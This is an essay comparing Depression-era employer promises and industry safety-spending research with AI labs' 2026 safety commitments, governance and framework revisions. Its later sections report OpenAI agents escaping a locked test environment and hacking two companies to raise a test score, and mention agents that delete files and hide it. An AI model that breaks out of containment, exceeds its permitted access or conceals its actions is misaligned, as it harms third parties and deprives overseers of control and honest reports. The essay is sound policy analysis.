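Moriguchi thinks culture, technology and politics each played some part in the two countries' divergence, but that none was enough by itself. Politics is the most serious rival explanation, because Japan's government became increasingly authoritarian and repressed unions from 1937. She replies that employers had already defeated a union bill in 1931, before the military took power, and that union membership kept growing until 1936. The comparison is still only rough evidence about the effect of a milder slump, but it agrees with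 the American company records, in which firms with smaller losses mostly kept their promises.

### How the law replaced one kind of promise and supported another

American workers who had lost trust in their employers wanted rules that an outsider could check. Their unions demanded that companies lay people off strictly by seniority and that independent arbitrators settle disputes. Many large employers came to accept detailed rules too, because these limited what unions could complain about. Neither side still wanted benefits that managers could grant or refuse at will, so explicit contracts replaced implicit ones. Companies either dropped these benefits, as many did with profit sharing, or wrote them into union contracts, as they often did with paid vacations and insurance.

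New Deal laws reinforced the change. By 1941 the labor board had used the 1935 Wagner Act to order 1,200 employer-sponsored councils to disband. The Social Security Act, also passed in 1935, created federal pensions and state unemployment insurance.

These laws affected employers with good records as well as bad ones. GE had to dissolve councils that dated as far back as 1918. Its free pension for factory workers had come through the Depression intact, but GE effectively ended it once the government provided one. Setting money aside had protected the pension against a slump, but not against a law that made it less useful to the company.

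In Japan, the lower house of parliament passed a bill to recognize unions in 1931, but industrialists and conservative peers blocked it in the upper house. A plan for unemployment insurance became the Retirement Allowance Fund Law of 1936. It required firms with at least 50 employees to set aside money for each employee, and it specified minimum payments. Firms whose own plans were good enough could carry on much as before. The law therefore made part of the existing promise compulsory and left employers a lot of discretion over the rest.

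Moriguchi argues that the laws differed partly because of how employers had behaved. Japanese business leaders could point to promises they had kept, while American ones had lost much of their credibility and lost more after the Senate's revelations about spying. She thinks that if the American economy had started to recover by 1931, Congress might not have passed such a sweeping ban on company councils. This can't be tested, but it suggests a problem for any industry that makes voluntary promises partly to avoid regulation. All its members benefit if the promises hold, but each may save money by breaking its own and relying on the others to protect the industry's reputation.

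### The wage pledge of 1929

American employers tried making a joint promise in 1929. On November 21, a few weeks after the stock market crash, President Hoover met 23 business leaders at the White House, including the heads of GM, Ford, U.S. Steel and GE. The business leaders declared that they would "not initiate any movement for wage reduction". That afternoon, union leaders agreed to withdraw demands for higher pay. Two weeks later, Hoover repeated his request to more than 400 business leaders, who set up a committee of 140 to coordinate the effort (Rose 2010, *Hoover's Truce*).

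The pledge carried no penalty, but Hoover pressed companies in public and in private to keep it, and newspapers treated a wage cut by any famous firm as major news. The pledge was also vague about whether it covered hourly rates or weekly pay. Employers took it to mean hourly rates and openly cut hours. By May 1931 average weekly earnings in manufacturing were 12 percent below their 1929 level, even though most companies at the November meeting had left their wage scales unchanged.

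On that narrow reading, the pledge held for almost two years. Among the companies at the meeting whose dates Rose could establish, only American Radiator cut hourly wages before October 1931, about 26 months after the economy peaked. In the previous slump, most of these companies cut wages after about 14 months. Rose dates GE's first cut to March 1932, though Moriguchi puts it in late 1931.

As prices fell, keeping the pledge cost employers more in real terms, because the same hourly wage bought more. *What - or Who - Started the Great Depression?* (Ohanian, 2009) reports that by late 1931 real hourly earnings in manufacturing had risen by more than 10 percent, while total hours worked had fallen by over 40 percent. Employers had asked early that year to cut wages, and Hoover had refused. In September U.S. Steel and Bethlehem Steel announced cuts anyway, and GM, Ford, DuPont and others followed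 within about two months. Ohanian notes that this came after Hoover refused to support the Swope plan, which would have let industries form cartels. Employers may have felt they owed him less after that, but they would probably have broken the pledge anyway because the slump had lasted so long and credit was short.

Ohanian thinks the pledge mattered enormously, and estimates that high wages and shorter hours had reduced national output by about 18 percent by the end of 1931. He argues that employers agreed to it because Hoover offered to protect them from unions in return. He calculates that complying was profitable for a firm if refusing meant at least a 10 percent chance each year that its workers would unionize.

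But Ohanian puts the wages that firms actually paid into his model and attributes them to Hoover, so the model can't show whether firms would have cut wages sooner without him. The size of the effect also depends on treating the high wages as permanent. Ohanian acknowledges that earlier models with temporary high wages and no shorter workweek produced a fall in output of only about 4 percent.

Rose tests the effect on wages more directly by comparing 55 large firms. Those at the November meeting waited nearly three months longer than the others to cut wages, but the difference is no longer statistically significant once he accounts for industry. It also shrinks to little more than a month if he leaves out four firms that cut very early. The biggest employers tended to wait longer whether or not they had met Hoover. Industries with more representatives at the larger December conference did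 not hold wages any longer than the rest.

Rose's method would miss any delay that Hoover caused across the whole economy, so the pledge may have had more influence than these comparisons show. But there is only weak evidence that signing it changed what a particular company did. The same caution applies to joint statements by AI labs, since firms can honor a pledge for years because it requires little beyond what they were already inclined to do.

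The pledge did make the eventual breach very public. The *New York Times* reported that Hoover was shocked by the steel companies' cuts and that his associates recalled what industry leaders had promised. The publicity didn't stop other companies from following, perhaps because each attracted less blame once U.S. Steel had gone first.

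## Safety spending in other industries when money is short

Factory workers in 1932 knew at once when their employer canceled paid vacations. If it had stopped inspecting its boilers instead, they and the people living near the plant might never have found out. Many of an AI lab's safety promises are more like the boiler inspections, because the people they protect can't see whether the lab is keeping them. Economists have studied what happens to this kind of spending in other industries when money is short, mostly by counting the injuries, accidents and pollution that follow.

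### Why safety is easy to cut

A firm that postpones maintenance or shortens training saves money immediately, and usually nothing goes wrong for a while. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, point out that safety spending pays off slowly and serious accidents are rare, so managers find it hard to show investors what the money achieves. Most companies don't track how much they spend on safety, whereas debt payments have a fixed amount and due date.

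Suppose skipping this year's maintenance saves a firm $3 million and adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 million accident three years from now. The expected loss is $5 million. The healthy firm from the earlier examples, whose discount factor is 0.9, values that loss today at 0.9³ × $5 million, or about $3.6 million, so it does the maintenance. The struggling firm, whose discount factor is 0.54, values it at only $0.8 million and skips the work.

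If a firm cuts safety spending and later has an accident, probably nobody will ever connect the two. Suppose the cut raises the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 2 percent. The firm will most likely have no accident at all, and if it does have one, there is an even chance that it would have happened anyway. Investigators can sometimes trace an accident to a cut by examining the wreckage. After an explosion killed 15 workers at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve.

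### Debt, cash and workplace injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records from 2002 to 2009 with the accounts of 2,251 American companies. When a workplace appeared more than once, they could compare its injury rates across years. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or about 22 percent of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the following year. The rate of injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day was 6.5 percent higher. These effects are modest but larger than existing estimates of how much an inspection that ends in a fine reduces injuries.

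A company's past debt predicted injuries and its future debt did not, which makes it less likely that injuries were causing the debt. But cash flow and cash balances stopped predicting injuries once Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself over time, so they looked for events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety.

Three events changed how much cash companies had. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a low tax rate, rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash for their other businesses, and the credit crisis hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due in 2008. Injuries fell after the two windfalls and rose after the credit squeeze. A one-standard-deviation change in cash flow corresponds to a change in injuries of 8.4 to 11.9 percent.

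Of the three tests, the credit crisis is the closest to a financial shock at an AI lab. Its effect was small. Compared with the other companies, injury rates at the exposed companies rose by roughly 3 percent of the average rate. It is also the least reliable test, because the two groups were in different industries and their injury rates were already moving differently before the crisis. The result mostly held up when Cohn and Wardlaw matched the groups on one characteristic at a time. The weakness of the oil test is that it covers only 19 companies.

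A 2023 working paper, *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety*, also finds that workplaces become more dangerous after a company violates the terms of a loan and its creditors gain more say in how it is run.

Filer and Golbe, however, found in 2003 that firms with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that the sample was small, and that a firm short of money can cut safety in ways that cause injuries without breaking any rule.

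Private equity buyouts usually load a company with debt, yet *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting drop in injuries after buyouts of publicly traded firms. The drop was between 11 and 15 percent, according to the Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces*. In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues found no such drop at companies that were already private, and they linked the improvement at public ones to relief from the stock market's pressure for quick results. So debt may be less harmful to safety than shareholder pressure for short-term profits.

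### Airlines

In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose asked whether less profitable airlines have more accidents. She compared the yearly accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin the year before (profit before interest and taxes as a share of revenue). She controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes and the hazards of flying in Alaska.

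An airline margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is of borderline statistical significance, but the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own average. That counts against the simplest alternative explanation, that competent managers both make more money and avoid crashes.

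The link seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. Accidents are so rare that this difference could be chance. Reported incidents, which are hazardous events that stop short of an accident, are much more common and show a sharper difference. At small airlines, one extra percentage point of profit margin went with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents, while large airlines reported more incidents when they were more profitable. But incident reports are less reliable than accident counts, because a careful airline may report a larger share of its incidents than a careless one.

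A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10 percent deviation from the target, in either direction, went with a 7 percent lower chance of an accident. Perhaps an airline just short of its target can still reach it by trimming maintenance, whereas one far below can't. EHS Today's *Are Injuries Still the ‘Cost of Doing Business’ at Some Companies?* reports a similar finding by the accounting researchers Caskey and Ozel that injury rates were 12 percent higher at companies straining to meet or just beat analysts' profit forecasts.

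These results don't fit the simple model well, in which a firm behaves worse the closer it gets to bankruptcy. They suggest watching a lab as it approaches a promised release date or a funding round, even if it has plenty of cash.

### When business is too good

Metal mines provide the best evidence that money isn't the only constraint on safety. An individual American mine can't control world metal prices, so Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, could use price changes to see what happens when a mine's product suddenly becomes more valuable. They combined three decades of prices for 16 metals with each mine's injury and inspection records.

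Mines became less safe when the prices of their products rose, the opposite of what we would expect if profits made them safer. A 1 percent price increase led to 0.15 percent more injuries per full-time worker in the next quarter. Inspectors also found 0.13 percent more violations. New and inexperienced workers accounted for part of the rise in injuries, but experienced workers also got hurt more often. Severe injuries, which are hard to hide, increased too.

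Charles and colleagues attribute this to the production a mine loses when it spends time on safety. Miners produce no ore while they are in training, and the lost ore is worth more when prices are high. Higher prices also give mines more cash for safer equipment, but this effect was smaller.

They then separated the two effects by looking at companies that own mines producing different metals. When the price of copper rises, a company with a copper mine and a silver mine has more cash to spend on both, but an hour's work at the silver mine is worth no more than before. In such cases, injuries fell at the mine whose metal had not gone up in price. A shortage of cash therefore makes mines more dangerous, and so does a rise in the price of the metal they produce.

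This is close to the distinction between a financial shock and a competitive shock. A lab in a tight race resembles a mine when prices are high, because it gives up more than usual for every week it spends on testing. Giving that lab more money would not remove the temptation to test less. The comparison is imperfect because high metal prices help every producer, while in a race one lab's gain may be another's loss.

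### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care program is probably the closest precedent for the AI labs' joint pledges. The industry's American trade association set it up in 1989, after public opinion of chemical companies had been falling for years and an accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices.

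The codes told companies what to do but not what to achieve. For example, they required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much. Each company graded its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

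*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested the program using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. The study weighted the toxic emissions that plants must report to the government by how poisonous each chemical is, and compared each plant with others of its size and type.

Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. The two groups had improved at about the same rate before the program, but after 1990 members cleaned up more slowly than non-members. Non-members' yearly improvement rose by about 11 percentage points and members' by about 2. Members' slower progress relative to their peers was no longer statistically significant in tests that compared each firm with itself, so King and Lenox are cautious about saying that the program did harm, though they are more confident that it didn't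 help.

They suggest that membership hid poor performance by making clean and dirty companies look alike, and that after an accident a company could cite its membership as evidence that it had not been negligent. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could report real progress while falling behind its competitors.

Two later papers by the same pair of economists estimate that the program increased pollution but reduced accidents. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimates that it raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent relative to comparable plants. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) finds that it reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent. A different method gives a reduction of only 0.66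 per 100 plants, which would be about 15 percent on the same baseline, so the size of the reduction is very uncertain.

The most likely reason for the contrast is that accidents hurt the company itself, while pollution mostly harms other people. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran note in a presentation of their work that accidents cost the American chemical industry $3 billion to $5 billion a year. A voluntary program may help companies do what is already in their interest, for instance by spreading good methods, but fail when the benefit goes to outsiders.

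The association made outside certification mandatory from 2005. Two studies of the years 1996 to 2010 found no clear improvement, even though the requirement addressed the program's most obvious weakness. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) detected no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities, and *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) detected none on emissions at 821 plants. The studies could have missed a small benefit, particularly for accidents, which are rare. Still, the results suggest that the auditors AI labs have agreed to hire may not change much on their own, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a procedure without establishing that it works.

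Both studies cover the 2008 crisis, but they compare members with non-members before and after certification, so they don't show whether members kept their promises better when credit became scarce. Data from the 2020 shock are even harder to use because Covid infections distorted workplace illness figures.

### Regulation, insurance and liability

It is unclear whether markets alone reward safety enough. Cohn and Wardlaw found that a company's value was 6.1 percent lower when its injury rate was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that injuries are expensive for shareholders. But Pagell, Parkinson and colleagues followed more than 100,000 organizations in Oregon over 25 years and found that those with safer workplaces were less likely to survive (*The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, 2020). Most of the Oregon organizations were presumably much smaller than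 the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's data, and a small firm may close before its safety measures pay off.

Insurance can make a firm pay for a safety cut right away instead of after an accident. In the maintenance example, an insurer that noticed the skipped work could immediately raise the premium by $5 million. The firm saves only $3 million by skipping the work, so even the struggling firm would do the maintenance if it were required to have insurance. Insurers can only adjust premiums this way if they know roughly how likely an accident is and can see what the firm has stopped doing.

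The threat of a lawsuit deters a firm less if it couldn't pay the damages. If the firm in the example has only $200 million, it can't lose more than that in a $500 million accident. One percent of $200 million is $2 million, so skipping the maintenance would be profitable even if the firm cared about the future as much as the present.

Regulators can punish a company for cutting safety spending before anyone gets hurt. Rose suggests that tighter federal inspection may be one reason why profits mattered less to safety at the largest airlines, although those airlines may also have found it easier to raise cash. But in mining, violations rise with the price of metal even though government inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year.

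A regulator can also help enforce a voluntary program. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which one scholar credits with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice sent its assessment of a member to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also faced little competition, so they lost fewer customers by being cautious than an AI lab might.

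### What carries over to AI labs

The same mechanism applies well to AI labs. A lab can shorten its testing or dismiss its safety researchers as quickly as a factory can postpone maintenance, and technology firms have already made such cuts to their trust-and-safety teams. The damage might appear only several models later, if at all. The mining results also give some reason to think that a rich lab in a race will skimp on safety, and the chemical industry's record suggests that labs will protect their own property better than the public. But each of these inferences rests largely on evidence from one industry.

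The effect sizes found in other industries can't be used to estimate how much a fall in revenue would raise an AI lab's risk of causing a catastrophe. American employers reported 2.5 million nonfatal injuries in 2024, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workplace Injuries Plunge After Enforcement, Culture Shift* (2026), enough for researchers to detect a change of a few percent. There is no comparable count of AI catastrophes. Even fatal plane crashes were too rare for Rose to model precisely, since the airlines she studied averaged about one each every six years.

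She dealt with this by including nonfatal accidents, reasonably assuming that they have the same causes as fatal ones. Labs could similarly count cases of someone getting past a misuse filter. But these failures may not have the same causes as a catastrophe, and a lab that looks harder will find more of them.

Without a record of losses, insurers can't confidently price a catastrophe, and the damage could exceed what any lab could pay. Insurance and liability are therefore likely to restrain labs less than they restrain airlines, at least for the worst outcomes. Outsiders have to judge labs mainly by what they put into safety, such as staff and weeks of testing, even though members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program could satisfy codes based on such inputs while falling behind on pollution.

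## What safety practices earn for AI labs, and who can punish a breach

General Electric workers who lost their paid vacations in the Depression knew what the company had promised them, and a few years later they could vote for a union. Most of the people an AI lab's safeguards protect have no comparable power over the lab. If a model helped someone start an epidemic, the victims would mostly be people who had never worked for its developer or bought anything from it. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly says that people have borne the harms AI has already done mostly without consent or return.

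Punishing a lab for breaking a safety promise is therefore up to those who deal with it, such as its researchers, customers and investors, and the governments it answers to. In the simple formula, B is the value of their cooperation to the lab. In the 1920s, employers wanted the cooperation of the same people who received the benefits, so a breach offended people the employer needed. A lab, however, can break a safety promise to the public without offending anyone whose cooperation it needs.

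Much of the evidence on what safety earns comes from Anthropic, which has made safety part of its brand and had to describe its business to investors before it went public in November 2026. Safety should pay there if it pays anywhere, so Anthropic, like Moriguchi's fourteen firms, is probably more favorable than the typical case.

### Researchers

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that competition can make labs safer, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because it was known for some responsible practice. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. After a few candidates have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes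 have a similar effect.

Researchers have punished a lab before, and more severely than a machinist could have punished a welfare employer. Seven OpenAI employees left and founded a competitor, Anthropic, in 2021. Former employees quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said the seven left mainly because they felt OpenAI's leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough, and some also mentioned personal conflicts. Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, though its value has since fallen toward $1 trillion.

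Amodei's account is weaker evidence of what a typical safety practice earns. He doesn't name the practices or estimate how many recruits each one brought in, and he has an obvious interest in the theory being true. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) he points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise a safety practice whether or not they care about it. Rivals may therefore overestimate how much candidates care. Candidates also compare pay, shares and colleagues. Some researchers do choose employers partly on safety, but it's unclear how many, or how much a lab would lose by disappointing them.

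The most famous resignation of 2026 was prompted by worry about the future rather than by a breach. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic for its safety reputation and quit in September after four months, according to The State of AI. He left two months before any of his shares would have vested, and his post announcing the decision had more than 115 million views (Mills 2026, *Scoop*). He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected trouble because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

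If safety-minded people leave a lab that has so far kept its word, the lab gains less by continuing to keep it. By November other former allies had also turned against Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered it the "most likely company to get everyone killed". Several critics argue that Anthropic has pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI without human direction. Amodei concedes that a leading lab speeds up the field, but thinks it can also move other labs further toward good practice. Mowshowitz replies that even Anthropic's standards are inadequate, so getting other labs to improve their practices doesn't make up for speeding up AI development.

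Staff are best placed to notice a breach, since they know whether testing was rushed or a safety team lost its computing power. They can quit, warn recruits or go public, but their shares can discourage them. If they leave before their shares vest, they give up a good deal of money, like the GM workers who forfeited the company's contribution to their savings. Once their shares vest, they can afford to leave, but they lose money if their criticism lowers the share price. Coxon made a point of saying that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation.

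Researchers may also become less valuable to labs. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that its models do a growing share of its research, including safety research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A lab that needs fewer people has less to fear from resignations, and fewer people inside it can see what it is doing.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

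On July 28, 2026, employees of rival labs published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, including some from people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta (SiliconANGLE 2026, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*). By August 2 it had 1,324, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison 2026).

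In the theory of implicit contracts, workers who can share information can punish a firm together, and this letter showed that safety-minded staff at competing labs could find each other and agree on a text. But the letter asked the government to act, and a researcher at Anthropic took little risk by signing something that Amodei had also signed. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, but placed the need for it "at some point in the future" (Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*). The letter is good evidence that many staff want the option of a slowdown, but it does little to show that they would leave a lab that refused one.

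In a separate letter, nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Anthropic had refused to allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google and OpenAI were negotiating at the time to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

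### Business customers

Customers can hurt a lab quickly because many can switch to another model. But evidence from 2026 suggests that they mostly care about price and quality. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey of nearly 1,000 companies, 40 percent of which said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 percent. One executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Anthropic's revenue grew 45 percent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by its standards. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz attributes the slow growth partly to customers' dislike of several of Anthropic's models and to a strong rival from OpenAI. He doesn't suggest that anyone left because of weak safeguards.

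Customers may even punish a lab for keeping a promise. Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts, Nolan reports.

A bank that uses an AI agent wants it not to leak account details or delete records. Whether the same model would help a stranger make a pathogen has no effect on the bank's work, and the bank couldn't easily tell if the lab had cut its biological testing from six weeks to two. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) advises companies that buy AI to negotiate for notice when promised protections change materially, a right to have problems fixed and, where feasible, a way out of the contract. These terms would make part of an implicit contract explicit, but a bank would presumably bargain for the protections that matter to its own work.

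### Accidents, lawsuits and insurance

The most credible benefit of safety practices to a lab is avoiding accidents. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training its models (Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Even a short pause sets a lab back in a close race, so labs have selfish reasons to contain their agents better.

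The incentive is weaker for the worst accidents, because a lab can't lose more than it is worth, and insurance may not cover the rest of the damage. Anthropic told investors that any single insurer, and perhaps even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep existing liability rules, but think liability can't make AI safe by itself.

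Lawsuits can also discourage openness, because a lab that writes down its doubts gives future plaintiffs better evidence than one that never investigates. As Chakravorti notes, Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public statements about AI's risks "may be used against us in litigation". Courts can force a lab to hand over internal documents, which may reveal a breach that nobody outside knew about, but usually after someone has been hurt.

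### Governments

Governments have the most power to act for the public. They can cancel contracts, pass laws and demand information that other outsiders can't see. Labs hope a reputation for safety will make officials friendlier, and it may help them be heard when laws are drafted. Anthropic gave Congress a draft AI bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judges the draft stronger than a competing bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill. Amodei has since argued that a federal law should mostly leave states free to go further.

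But political goodwill depends on who is in office and what they want. Amodei counts Anthropic's support for SB 53, a California law on AI safety, among the choices that hurt the company commercially, because regulation was very unpopular at the time. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to give the military permission for every lawful use of its models. The government thus punished Anthropic for keeping a limit it had set, though it is supposed to punish labs that break their promises. The evidence that safety earns political goodwill is therefore mixed at best.

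### Investors

Anthropic's prospectus is useful evidence because a company can face legal trouble for misleading investors. The prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks it played down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concludes that Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators on its own, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company told investors that it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI.

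Chakravorti objects that Anthropic described AI's harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. He wants it to publish a second document on how its products could harm everyone else. He has an interest in the proposal, since he created a register of AI harms that would help fill such a document, but he is right that Anthropic's disclosure doesn't assess the harm to others. The company's duty to its shareholders was to tell them what might happen to their money.

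Shareholders can't do much about a broken safety promise except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of benefiting humanity. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects most of the directors, and a single share held by the founders carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Sharma explains that outside investors can sue to enforce the trust agreement only if they hold 10 percent of the relevant voting power for at least a year and until the lawsuit ends. At the company's recent value, that stake would probably cost tens of billions of dollars.

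This arrangement protects managers from impatient shareholders when they spend money on safety, but it also protects them if they stop. Much depends on the founders' convictions because, on Mowshowitz's reading, they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Investors don't necessarily dislike caution. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when it announced a delay in training its next model (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although one morning's trading is weak evidence.

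Sharma proposes that boards ask, before approving a launch, what a 90-day delay would do to the company's cash, customers and pay. If the budget already covers a delay, managers have less reason to override the safety team, much as General Electric had less reason to cancel pensions it had already funded. Anthropic could afford a delay, with $131 billion on hand, though it has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing.

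### Which practices pay for themselves

Besides guarding its weights, a selfish lab would work on making its models follow instructions, since customers don't want an agent that deletes files and hides it. It would also keep agents inside their test environments, because an escape could be expensive and embarrassing. A lab has reason to do these things without the threat of outside punishment, although it might do less of them than the public would like.

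Most customers never notice strict biological filters, and the biologists who do are often the ones whose legitimate questions they block. Holding back a finished model brings in no revenue. When Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, listed conduct he thought contradicted its safety mission, Amodei answered with a list of choices that he said had been very costly. According to Mowshowitz's summary, the list includes Anthropic's biological filters, its delay of a model called Mythos and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices cost the company a substantial amount, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several cases.

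Calvin's list included heavy spending to speed up AI research and the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Both lists can be accurate, because a lab can pay for unusually strict filters and still decide that stopping alone is too expensive. Anthropic also made its sacrifices while its revenue was growing fast, so they are weak evidence of what it would give up in a bad year.

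The Race to the Top should spread cheap practices much better than expensive ones. Suppose a rival loses recruits worth $100 million a year because it lacks a safety practice. It will copy the practice if doing so costs $20 million, but not if doing so delays every model and costs $2 billion. The blog post *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* (Tech Trenches) makes a similar argument about Anthropic. The company's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended the change to its commitment by saying that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". But Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute says the company was dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing (AI Now Institute, *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*).

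The labs' written policies fit this view only loosely. Eight of the twelve frameworks that METR compared set conditions for halting development, which is more than one would expect if labs copied only practices that require little sacrifice, but such a condition requires no sacrifice until a model meets it. The use of outside evaluators with employee-like access may become a better test. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally, and the White House accord of September 2026 advocated similar steps for the whole industry. If rivals now do the same, it will be hard to know whether they are trying to please recruits or the government.

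Once every lab has adopted a practice, it no longer helps any of them recruit, but no lab wants to be the only one without it. That reason to keep the practice is much weaker if the lab best known for it drops it first, as U.S. Steel did with the wage pledge in 1931.

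## The texts of the labs' frameworks, how they have changed and which parts are law

Anthropic, the lab best known for promising to stop if it couldn't make a model safe, dropped that promise in February 2026. This broke no enforceable contract, since labs can change their frameworks at will. A framework's wording still matters, because it affects who inside the lab has to agree to a change and how easily outsiders can see that the lab has broken a promise.

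### From pausing to reporting

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other company had a safety framework. It set out a series of AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described this as a public promise to hold back any potentially catastrophic model until safeguards had made the risk acceptable.

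The promise always had an exception. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, point out that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened this exception a great deal. Under a footnote, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

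Other revisions gave Anthropic more flexibility. In 2024 it allowed six months of improvements to a model between full assessments, up from three, because the shorter interval had forced teams to test often instead of testing well. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third level of security, ASL-3, it decided that ASL-3 didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic reasoned that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting past a model's filters, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect that danger. The argument is sensible, but outsiders can't easily tell a correction like this from a lab lowering a standard in order to meet it.

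Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, was a complete rewrite. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons and promised to maintain them whatever its rivals did. It moved more demanding safeguards, such as security that could keep out government hackers, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, and a risk report every three to six months.

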